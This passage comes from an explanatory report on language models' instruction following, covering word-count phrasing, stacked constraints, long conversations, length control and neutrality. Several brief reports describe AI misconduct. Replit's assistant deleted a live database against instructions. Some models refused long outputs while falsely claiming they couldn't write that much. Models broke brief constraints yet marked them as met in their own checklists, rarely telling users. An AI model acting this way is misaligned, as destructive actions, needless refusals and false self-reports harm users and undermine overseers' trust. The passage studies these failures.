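Worst-wording compliance is 28.9%, and the wording gap is 21.2 points. Negation alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the instruction at the top of the table is a double negative. Zhan and colleagues also tested two longer affirmative instructions on nine of the models. With this group, "Answer using exactly N words" scored 54.9%, and the longer "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" scored 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the number at the end, scored 36.7%. That is only 2.9 points above the 33.8% for the "avoid any other number" wording, the worst of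 the original six.

Individual models didn't all follow this order. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 80.7% of the time with the plain instruction, 83.0% with "avoid any other number" and 35.7% with the affirmative wording that ended in the number. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% to 5.0% when told to avoid other numbers. Phrasing exact word counts positively is reasonable advice on average, but it would have misled someone using Opus.

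Wording can also change which model ranks higher. With "Use no word count except N", compliance fell to 18.7%, and 24.1% of model pairs swapped order compared with the plain instruction, with Claude Opus 4.8 dropping from first place to fifth. Few people would write that sentence, so the result is better evidence of how fragile a ranking based on one template can be than of how models perform in everyday use. But a less obscure instruction, "Your answer should have no length other than N words", also lowered compliance by 12.2 points, even though all five people who read it agreed every time that it asked for exactly N words.

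The scoring method can exaggerate how much rewording a prompt affects a model's performance. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models standard test questions in 12 different templates. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under a rigid scoring method. When an LLM judge decided whether each answer was right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

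This criticism applies only partly to WISE, because a rigid program won't mark a correct answer wrong when the test is an exact word count. It's more relevant to a smaller WISE test that required JSON and nothing else, in which many answers failed because the model had wrapped the JSON in code formatting. The "avoid" wording did best on that test, with 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive wording. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers, and the graders gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of questions. For the other 27%, the template affected whether the answer was right, even though average accuracy hardly changed.

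WISE's low rates don't apply directly to a 200-word summary, because its answers had 5 to 12 words and a miss of one word counted as a failure. The models missed by 0.71 words on average with the plain instruction and by 2.96 when told to avoid other numbers. When Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time with the positive wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording. Asking for a range, where one is acceptable, raised compliance and made wording less important. But wording still mattered for another easier count, a keyword that had to appear exactly once, where the same six models fell from 77.4% with the positive wording to 44.3% with the "avoid" wording.

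GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't draft and count before answering. Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually made models more reliable on related prompts, though it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 might well have scored higher than its 62.7% on the plain instruction. None of these tests included a request for political neutrality, where replacing "impartial" with "balanced" may change the request itself.

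### When an average is enough

Most people don't need a system to succeed ten times out of ten. If a summary runs slightly over its word limit, the user can cut a sentence. People don't succeed every time either. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, a single person working without tools solved 90.8% of the original prompts.

An average compliance rate is enough when someone will notice each failure, each is easy to fix, and the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each one. An operator who requests 1,000 summaries under a length limit from a system with 96% compliance should expect to shorten about 40 of them, whether or not the failures cluster. However, the average has to come from similar requests, worded much like the operator's own.

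A high success rate on single requests isn't enough when one failure spoils everything that depends on it. If an overnight job needs ten valid JSON files in a row and each has an independent 96% chance of being valid, the job will finish only 66% of the time. A high success rate also isn't enough when nobody checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Earlier successes don't make up for a failure like that, so an action that can't be undone needs a control outside the model as well as a high pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed).

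Users also overlook some failures. A reader who agrees with landlords may not notice that a summary of a rent-control debate left out the tenants' best argument. If these failures cluster on certain topics, an operator could find that 96% of all summaries are neutral even though every summary on one topic leans the same way.

The right stricter measure depends on who controls the wording. An operator who writes one system prompt can try several versions and keep the best, so the worst wording matters little, but the chosen one has to work on every repeat. The maker of a public chatbot can't choose how users phrase a word limit. Reliable@k and worst-wording compliance are better guides there, because a phrasing that fails most of the time will repeatedly fail the users who write that way.

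## Several constraints at once and over a long conversation

The rent-control request contains three constraints: a word limit, neutrality and a flag for legal risk. If a system meets each one 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will meet all three about 73% of the time (0.9³).

The 90% is the *constraint-level pass rate*, the share of individual constraints that the outputs meet. The 73% is the *task-level pass rate*, the share of tasks on which the output meets every constraint. For a task with k constraints, the score is the product v₁ × … × v_k of the verifiers' results, so a single 0 fails the task. Someone who wants to publish the summary without editing it needs a high task-level rate.

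The drop from 90% to 73% assumes that the three constraints fail independently. The system would meet all three 90% of the time if they always failed on the same requests, and 70% of the time if no two ever failed together. For ten constraints the range is 0 to 90%, so we can infer little about the task-level rate from the constraint-level rate unless we know how the failures overlap. When failures cluster on hard tasks, as they did across repeats and rewordings, the task-level rate is higher than independence would predict. Adding a constraint can also make the others harder to meet, in which case the 90% rate no longer applies to each of them.

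### Rates measured alone and in company

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the multiplication directly. They attached one to ten compatible instructions to each of 216 task descriptions from IFEval, so the task stayed the same while the number of instructions grew. The ten models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between predicted and observed rates is still informative.

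GPT-4o followed all ten instructions in 21% of the prompts that contained ten. Its 94% success rate on single instructions would predict 54% (0.94^10). With ten instructions in the prompt, it followed 85% of the individual ones, which predicts 20% (0.85^10), close to the observed rate. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison for six models, using each instruction's own success rate. When they measured those rates with each instruction given alone, their predictions of how often a model would follow every instruction were off by an average of 21 points for five instructions and 34 points for ten. When they measured the rates with the other instructions present, the predictions were off by 4 and 2 points.

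So the failures in this test were close to independent, and the error came from assuming that a rate measured for one constraint alone stays the same when other constraints are added. An operator who tests a word limit by itself will probably overestimate how often the system follows it inside a full system prompt.

Compliance fell far more for some rules than for others. In a parallel test on Python code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines to 79 characters 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%. The cause may be the licence notice that one of the other rules required. Some lines of its standard text are 78 characters long, so adding a comment mark and a space takes them past the limit. GPT-4o still met all six rules in 68% of cases, so it was possible to follow them together, but one rule could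 easily make another harder to follow.

Nobody can test every combination, since 15 instructions alone allow up to 3,003 sets of five. A simple statistical model that used only the number of instructions worked well as a substitute. When fitted to prompts with up to nine instructions, it predicted the task-level rate at ten to within 3 points on average, but the error was 15 points when it was fitted to prompts with up to five. It seems safer to test prompts with about as many instructions as the real one than to extrapolate from short ones. The choice of verifier also matters more as constraints are added. With ten instructions, GPT-4o as a judge passed 66% of outputs, while the checking programs passed 21%.

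### Solvable tasks that models still fail

COMPLEXIF, the November 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests newer models on harder constraints. To create the tasks, a language model removed the output requirements from real benchmark requests and kept the topics. It then planned the user's side of a conversation, with one constraint in the opening message and any others in later messages. A program discarded a task if rewording a constraint changed any number or quoted phrase in it.

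GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then played the assistant and attempted the final answer up to eight times. The team kept a task only if at least one attempt met every constraint, then balanced the remaining tasks to get 1,245. Every tested model received the same conversation, including the earlier assistant replies, and wrote only the final answer.

This filter removes contradictory combinations, but it requires only one success in eight attempts. In an analysis of 1,168 of the tasks, 421 were not solved by any of the 14 models.

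Gemini 3.1 Pro's 48.4%, the best task-level pass rate, was almost twice the average of 25.1%. The rates fell steeply with each added constraint.

| Task-level pass rate | One constraint | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
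| *Average constraint-level rate* | *33.4%* | *40.1%* | *37.6%* |

When given three constraints, most models complied about a third as often as when given one, whether their compliance with one was high or low. The exceptions were the two Gemini models, which complied about half as often.

The constraint-level rate didn't fall as constraints were added, whereas GPT-4o's did in the earlier test. The filter may partly explain this, because the three-constraint tasks that passed it probably contain constraints that are easier or more compatible. The rate of meeting all constraints together was also higher than the product of the individual rates, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet. Failures cluster in those tasks, but multiplying the rates assumes that failures are independent.

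The low scores are weak evidence of how models handle a request for 200 words, because the format constraints are deliberately hard. One requires a story of 26 sentences whose first letters run from A to Z. Twelve of the models never managed it in 369 attempts. Another requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed it in one poem by following "sea" with "Sea-light".

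Models met 90.6% of the requirements about tone, persona and scope, which come from a separate set of 1,471 tasks averaging 6.8 requirements each. If the misses had fallen at random, models would have met every requirement in about 53% of tasks, allowing for the different number of requirements in each. They did so in about 65%, so the misses were concentrated in fewer tasks here too. The share of tasks passed still fell from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20. A business that writes fifteen ordinary rules into its system prompt could therefore find that most answers break at least one. Changing the LLM judge changed a model's task-level score by 5 to 9 points.

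Reasoning before answering helped considerably. Turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the format tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, and GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low effort to 23.1% at high effort. By comparison, going from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion one added about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened Qwen3.5's output from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. It makes the ranking harder to interpret, because in the main results the proprietary models had reasoning on and nearly all the open ones had it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which got 31.5%.

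### Ten turns and fifty turns

Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length on compliance between four and ten user turns. They estimated a gain of half a point per turn, with a margin of error of about the same size. Models also met constraints given in the opening message as often as those given just before the final answer.

Results from SEQUOR, the May 2026 benchmark by Canaverde and colleagues, are much less reassuring. In each of its 1,400 simulated conversations, a user with a made-up profile asks a new question on each of 50 turns, and an LLM judge checks every reply against all the constraints in force. With a single constraint, stated at the start, accuracy averaged over 11 models fell by 26% between the first and last turns. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start.

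The largest drop, 63%, came when the user started with one constraint and built up to three. Having more constraints by the end explains only part of the drop, because once the third was added, the models did worse than in conversations where all three had applied from the start. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, ended below 60% in both conditions with three constraints. Most of the other models tested were open, and the test did not include the largest proprietary ones.

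Accuracy recovered whenever the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, even at turn 41, so a model can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation. Compliance seems to depend on how long ago the user gave the instruction. It often declined faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

Conversation length, fifty turns versus ten, can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because SEQUOR's accuracy also fell in the five or ten turns between replacements. The source of the earlier replies may also contribute. COMPLEXIF supplies replies that a strong model wrote in advance, while SEQUOR makes each model continue from its own. In SEQUOR, a model that exceeds a word limit in turn 6 then has a long answer in its context, which may make another long answer more likely.

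The tasks differ too. In COMPLEXIF, the user often asks for revisions of one text, so the previous draft may already follow the constraint. In SEQUOR, the model has to apply the constraint to a new question every time.

COMPLEXIF could also have missed a real decline. Its shortest conversations have four user turns, so it can't detect a decline between the first turn and the fourth. The team also discarded conversations that the strong model failed all eight times, which may have hidden some failures caused by length.

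Part of SEQUOR's decline, on the other hand, may be due to missing text. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, possibly including the constraint. Yet accuracy also fell by 27% in a mixed condition where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns. Neither study varied these features one at a time. Rerunning COMPLEXIF with each model's own replies would be a good first test.

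### Forgetting a rule or deferring to the latest message

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether a model that breaks a rule from earlier in a conversation has forgotten it. They copied the conversation at the point of failure and asked the model in the copy to restate the rule. Each conversation in their main test has one lasting constraint, and a reply passes only if it both obeys the constraint and answers the current question.

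Seven models scored between 62.4% and 100%. The average barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, much as in COMPLEXIF. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on COMPLEXIF's unusual formats, did worst here and produced 47 of the 79 failures. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model restated the rule correctly. Excluding Gemini, this happened in 27 of 32 failures.

A follow-up tested the other six models over 50 turns. By then, they could restate every numerical constraint but complied with only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the response, so reminding a model of its word limit may not help if it has trouble counting.

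Some later messages make an earlier rule harder to follow. A user who asks for 200 words and then says "add the landlords' view on repairs" hasn't said whether the limit still applies. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) studied this kind of pressure. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. In one version of the six-turn conversation, the user only said "Continue." In another, the user asked for changes, such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."

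The models restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy, but their proposals often departed from it. Kruthof counted the conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one in its final proposal. Under pressure, with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7% across models. Most of the departures that Opus marked were stretches rather than outright breaches. Human raters, however, found an outright breach in 36.6% of the proposals they read that were written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in one go.

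The "Continue" version had a much smaller effect on adherence, so the number of turns explains little of the loss. The timing also doesn't fit gradual forgetting. When Kruthof scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turn by turn, the share of non-compliant proposals rose from 42.1% to 78.9% at the second turn, the first with a request for changes.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the models deferred to the latest message. Some of that deference may be reasonable, since a user who asks for another component might accept a larger budget. Kruthof argues that deference can't be the only cause, because models responded so differently to identical prompts, but models may differ in how much weight they give to the newest request. The restatement test is also limited, because the brief was still in the context. A correct answer shows only that the model could reproduce the rule when asked, not how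 much the rule influenced the proposal.

The models rarely warned the user when they departed from a constraint, which may be worse for the user than the departure itself. Five of the models departed from a constraint 282 times and explicitly tried to renegotiate it only twice. The model's own closing checklist included the constraint in 229 cases and marked it as met in 223 of them. Having the model review the brief midway lowered the non-compliance rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. Counting the words is more reliable than asking a model whether it remembers the limit or kept to it.

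### Rules that the user withdraws

Users also drop rules, and the model then has to stop following them. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested whether models do this, and whether they follow the rules still in force, in conversations of four to eight turns where users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. Programs checked every answer. An answer *relapses* when it still follows a withdrawn rule. The team left out rules that an ordinary answer would often satisfy by accident.

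Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, followed 88.7% of active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. After the rules changed, it went back to the old ones about 11% of the time. Asking it to write out the current rules before each answer made both problems worse, because its lists were almost never right.

The October 2026 study then trained the model to keep such a list. The lists became accurate on 92% of turns with familiar types of rule, but on a test that included new types, the relapse rate rose from 13.0% to 24.6%. Training on ordinary single-turn constraints also raised it, to 16.4%. Teaching the model to obey rules had also made it obey withdrawn ones more often. A further training stage, which showed the model pairs of its own answers and rewarded the one without the relapse, cut the rate to 9.4%. However, the trained model scored lower on IFEval, at 66.0% instead of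 72.5%. In a second training run, the improvement on the original model's relapse rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

Varshney and Yadav also tried giving the model a correct list of rules at every turn, without training it. Relapse nearly tripled to 38.0% when the list named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. When the list named only the active rules, relapse stayed about the same, at 14.8%, and compliance with those rules improved.

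These results may not carry over to stronger models. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, ran a similar test on programming tasks, in which the user asked for extra functions and then withdrew one request. Qwen3 8B relapsed in 1.1% of cases with two constraints and 40.3% with eight, while two more capable models showed almost no relapse. Zhu also found that a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced relapse, so mentioning a dropped rule isn't always harmful. Rewriting the conversation as a single request with only the current rules worked better, and a user of a small model can do much the same by starting a new chat.

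Even strong models can return to an old rule if something keeps repeating it. In a small test by Zhu and Yuan with seven models and five scenarios, models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases when given an outdated reminder, and never when the reminder was up to date. Saved custom instructions could have the same effect, so a user who no longer wants a 200-word limit should delete it there as well as cancel it in the chat.

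## Length limits

The word limit is the easiest part of the rent-control request to check, but models still miss it. How often they miss it depends strongly on whether the user asks for "exactly", "at most", "at least" or "about" 200 words.

### Exactly, at most, at least and about

"Exactly 200 words" allows only one length. "At most 200" allows any shorter answer, so a model that tends to miss by 20 words can still comply by aiming for 170. "At least 200" has no upper bound, but the model needs enough material to reach 200 words. "About 200" needs a tolerance, and it gave the least stable results in the word-count pilot by Dong and colleagues.

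Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, scored each answer in two ways. *Length deviation* (LD) is the size of the miss relative to the request:

LD = (words produced − words requested) / words requested

*Length score* (LS) turns the deviation into a number from 0 to 100. For "exactly", it is

LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise.

Suppose a user requests 500 words and gets 430. The deviation is −70/500, or −14%. The length score for "exactly 500" is 100 × e^(−0.7), or 49.7. It is also 49.7 for "at least 500", but 100 for "at most 500", because the answer is within the limit. A 570-word answer, which is 14% too long, would score 75.6 for "exactly 500". Zhang and colleagues penalized short answers more heavily because a user can delete extra words more easily than write missing ones. Someone filling a fixed space on a page might want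 long answers penalized more heavily instead.

A model that wrote 210 words every time it was asked for at most 200 would score 90.5 on length without ever complying, so the length score is not a compliance rate.

### Results from 16 to 8,192 words

LIFEBench has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks are open questions, reasoning problems, creative writing and summaries of long documents. Each task is given with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and each length is set as an exact length, a maximum and a minimum, which makes 10,800 requests. LIFEBench tested 26 models available by spring 2025.

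When told to write a length "equal to" a target, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with a score of 75.4, and missed the target length by 13% on average. Scores for "equal to" instructions depended heavily on the target length. Nineteen models scored above 90 on "at most" instructions, and six did on "at least" instructions.

| Length score, "equal to" | 16 words | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
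|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 73.9 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 58.0 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 68.3 | 9.2 | 3.7 |

No model scored 40 or higher when the target was 8,192 words. Very short targets were also hard for some models, partly because a few extra words are a large share of a 16-word target.

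Whether "at most" or "at least" is harder to follow depends on how much the model would write without a limit. GPT-4o scored 100 for "at most 8,192 words" but 1.9 for "at least 8,192", where its responses fell short by 83% on average, at roughly 1,400 words. It could therefore meet the upper limit even if it ignored the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern at 16 words, scoring 99.7 for "at least" and 52.8 for "at most". A high score for an upper limit is weak evidence that the model follows length limits unless it would normally exceed that one.

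Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' advertised maximum output with the length of their answers. They asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer from models with a lower maximum. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen series, consistently met the target in the longest tenth of their answers, and only two Qwen models did so in the longest quarter. Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models reached their token maximum, but the other models that failed stopped far below theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens for that model, but such a figure doesn't mean that the model will write that much when asked.

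Some models stopped early or refused, sometimes falsely claiming that they couldn't write that much. When asked for 8,192 words, this happened in more than 10% of cases on average.

All these models are out of date, and nobody seems to have published LIFEBench scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or other leading models of late 2026. The nearest recent evidence is the WISE test of very short answers, in which Claude Opus 4.8 still missed the exact word count about a fifth of the time. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than OpenAI's earlier models, but inclined towards detailed, formatted responses. The newest models probably do better than those of 2025, though it is unknown how much better they are at 2,000 or 8,000 words.

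### Why models miss the target

Tokenization is a common explanation for why models miss word limits, and it may add to the error, but it can't explain most of it. Models process tokens while users count words, so even a perfect token count wouldn't give the number of words. If this were the main problem, though, models should be much better at token limits than at word limits. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on three small open models, which summarized US government reports to targets of 100 to 400 tokens or words. Llama 3.1 8B missed by an average of 109 tokens when the target was in tokens and 33 words when it was in words. The averages for Qwen3-8B were 52 tokens and 61 words.

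A better-supported explanation is that models don't keep an accurate count as they write. Xiao and colleagues gave each model its own finished summaries and asked how long they were. Both the estimates and the models' control of length got worse as the summaries got longer. The models tested in LIFEBench also reported their own word counts inaccurately. They tended to write too much when the limit was short and underestimate the count, and to write too little when it was long and overestimate the count. GLM-4-9B reported the number the user had requested.

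Models meet length targets much better when they are given a running word count. Xiao and colleagues had software pause the model at the end of each sentence and insert the number of words so far. For summaries by Qwen3-8B, the share within 10 words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and the average miss fell from 61 words to 21. A prompt can do something similar without extra software. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), the prompt makes the model write a countdown number before every word, so the number of words left is always in its context. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) has the model count words as it drafts, then produce the clean text.

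However, models' internal activations do contain rough information about length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to the activations of several open models. On school maths problems, the probe predicted the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answer before the first token with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. During the answer, it predicted the number of tokens remaining with an average error of 37, compared with 70 for the median. When the researchers changed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the answers got longer or shorter, so this information seems to affect the output. They showed this effect for only one model and one set of problems.

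*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that scaling certain internal units changes the length of the output. So a model can contain some information about how long its answer will be, but that information can be far too imprecise for meeting a 200-word limit. Most of the answers probed had no word limit.

A model can't go back and shorten text it has already produced, so it has to plan ahead, and an imprecise estimate of length does more harm. If it uses 150 words of a 200-word limit on the landlords' case, it has 50 left for the tenants' case and the legal risk. Reasoning before the answer lets it draft and revise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, wrote drafts, counted their words and rewrote them, which helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones.

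Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow length instructions better, but the evidence is mixed. Their results include six pairs of models with and without reasoning. On "equal to" length instructions, the reasoning version scored higher in four pairs, though by only 0.2 points in one of them, and lower in the other two. In one of those two, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.3.

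Training also makes models better at some lengths than others. LongWriter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write long texts, scored 26.1 at 8,192 words, up from the original model's 3.7, but 21.1 at 16 words, down from 47.0. The extra training seems to have raised the model's usual length more than it taught the model to follow word counts. This fits Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that models did worse on numbers outside the range they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals to write long texts in a model that had only been pretrained, so the effect doesn't come only from later stages of training.

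Models also tend to follow length instructions less well as the input grows. When Zhang and colleagues asked for continuations of short, medium and long versions of the same text, 21 of the 26 models showed this pattern. Summarizing, which had the longest inputs, was the hardest kind of task for 19 models. A user who attaches twelve reports on rent control should expect the model to follow a length limit less closely than it would for a short question.

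### LARFT: learning to count and to stop

Several of the same researchers then tried to fix the problem through training. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that models lack a proper internal representation of length, and that rewarding the right length without teaching this concept is inefficient. They call the mismatch between a model's representation of length and its behaviour the "cognition-action gap".

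LARFT trains a model on two tasks. In the first, the model writes four answers to a prompt with a word target. Each answer earns a reward of 1 minus the fraction by which its length misses the target, with a minimum of 0, so a 430-word answer to a 500-word request would get 0.86. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. In the second task, the model learns to count the words in one of its own answers. Even an answer that missed its target badly can be used here, because the correct response is its actual word count. The counting task's weight is highest at the start of training and gradually falls to zero.

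The team trained four small open models on 8,732 prompts with targets from 10 to 4,000 words and tested them on LIFEBench's targets below 4,000 words.

| LIFEBench length score | Untrained | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

These are large gains. For comparison, o3-mini averaged about 84 in the original study on targets up to 2,048 words, though the settings weren't identical. But even the best trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, missed the requested length by 10.8% on average, or about 22 words on a 200-word request.

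Most of the improvement came from the length reward alone, except in the smallest Qwen model. Counting practice alone barely changed the scores, moving Llama 3.2 3B from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. But when the team followed it with the length reward, the models scored 3.93 points higher on average than with the reward alone. So counting practice helps, but only when the model is also trained to use the count. This is compatible with the success of the running counter, which supplied the count while the model could still use it.

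Training on examples of the right length, without rewards, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average error on short texts from 24 to 48. The team suspects that the long examples dominated the training and that the model had no examples of wrong lengths to learn from.

LARFT harmed some other abilities more than the averages suggest. The paper reports a mean loss of 1.45 points on four general tests and describes the largest drop on three of them as 2.02 points. But in its results, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.5 to 74.5 on one of those three, a test of school maths. The length reward alone caused a similar drop, so the counting task probably wasn't the cause. Llama 3.1 8B also lost 4.5 points on IFEval, so training it to obey one kind of constraint made it somewhat worse at following others.

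### Verbosity, effort and token limits

Developers can also change length through settings, but none of the usual ones sets a specific word count. *Class ResponseTextConfig*, the documentation for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, says only that lower values of the verbosity setting give more concise responses. OpenAI recommends changing this setting instead of rewriting the prompt, which makes sense for someone who wants generally shorter answers and has no particular length in mind.

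Reasoning effort is a separate setting, which OpenAI describes as a way to get faster responses and use fewer tokens on reasoning before the final answer. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a setting with five levels, from low to max, that affects all the tokens a model produces. The setting is a "behavioral signal" rather than a strict budget. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes reply length, and Anthropic advises developers to ask for the length they want in the prompt. It gives the same advice for Claude Opus 5, whose default replies are longer than those of earlier Opus models.

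Lowering effort to get a shorter answer could therefore backfire, because the reply may stay just as long while the model has less opportunity to draft and count. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic recommends high effort when a task requires strict instruction following.

A maximum token count guarantees an upper limit, but on Claude it covers both reasoning and visible text, even when the user never sees the reasoning. If an operator allows 350 tokens for a 200-word summary, the reasoning may use most of them and leave the summary cut off or missing.

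It is less clear what happens when a verbosity setting conflicts with a written request, for example when an operator sets verbosity to high and a user asks for 200 words. OpenAI's introduction to the setting gives no rule for this. In a forum thread, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one user reported that the low setting had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Another post suggests that the setting reaches the model as a line of text with a number for the desired verbosity, and recommends a written target such as "one sentence (max 15 words)" instead.

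Forum posts are weak evidence, but reasoning effort reaches OpenAI's open models as text in this way. If verbosity works similarly, the model receives two instructions, and neither automatically overrides the other. The written number is more specific and may well prevail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* also recommends clear and concrete length constraints in the prompt. An operator who depends on the result should test it by sending the same 200-word request at all three verbosity levels and counting the words.

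### What gets cut, and what gets added

A model has to leave something out to meet a short limit, and qualifications are an obvious choice. Anthropic offers a sample brevity instruction for Claude Opus 5 that asks the model to keep disclaimers and caveats short and devote most of the response to the main answer. That suits many products, but in the rent-control summary, the legal risk that the user wants flagged might be one of those caveats.

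OpenAI's example of the verbosity setting shows a similar loss. GPT-5 mini wrote a sorting program that checked that the numbers were in order at medium and high verbosity, but left out the check at low. The shorter program still sorted the numbers, and many developers would prefer it, but it gave the user less evidence that it had worked. The example has one run at each level, so it only illustrates what can be lost.

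Long targets can lead to padding, and LIFEBench's length score doesn't measure quality. The LIFEBench team removed repetitive answers by hand in the test of maximum length, and the LARFT team discarded highly repetitive answers during training. Xiao and colleagues found that their running counter sometimes led models to reach the target length on general questions but give worse answers. Further training on examples that included the counter largely fixed this.

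In studies that measured quality, better length control often reduced it only slightly on average. With the sentence-by-sentence counter, Qwen3-8B's quality score for summaries with word targets fell from 4.95 to 4.93, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 4.81 to 4.72. The way a method intervenes matters more, since a rival method that inserted counts in the middle of sentences cut Llama's score to 3.54. In LARFT's test of long texts, writing quality rose for three of the four models and fell by half a point for the fourth.

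These scores could easily miss omissions that matter to a particular user. The judge in the summary test, DeepSeek-V3, rated coherence, consistency and relevance. A summary could score well on all three even if it left out an exception to the law or the evidence behind one side's main claim. To detect that, someone would have to list the points a full answer needs and check which remain at 200 words. This check is especially important for a summary of two opposing positions, because a model can meet the word limit by shortening one side's argument more than the other's.

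## What neutrality can mean and how it is measured

People who ask for neutrality mean different things by it, so giving tenants and landlords the same number of words in a summary wouldn't satisfy all of them. Some want the model to withhold its opinions, some want it to present both sides, and some want it to avoid loaded words. An operator whose customers vote for different parties may care most that the system helps all of them equally well.

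Suppose a system gives the tenants' case and the landlords' case 90 words each, states no view of its own, and calls the policy "tenant protection" throughout. Suppose also that most studies find the policy reduces the supply of rental homes, but most voters support it.

| What "neutrally" might mean | What a grader has to look at | This summary |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion from the model | The answer | Passes |
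| Both sides presented | The answer and a list of the sides | Passes |
| Neutral vocabulary | The answer and a view of which words are loaded | Fails |
| Coverage in proportion to the evidence | The answer and the research | Fails, with too little on supply |
| Coverage in proportion to public opinion | The answer and the polls | Fails, with too little on the tenants' case |
| Equal help to either side | Answers to two mirror-image requests | One answer can't settle it |

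No rewrite could meet every definition of neutrality in the table, because adding words to match the research would move the summary further from public opinion. A user who only asks the system to write "neutrally" leaves it to choose which definition to follow.

Developers' standards combine several of these meanings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms, and, on request, make the best case for most viewpoints in a form their supporters would recognize. It should also try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Someone therefore has to decide whether a consensus exists before checking whether Claude followed this last rule.

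### Why complete neutrality may be impossible

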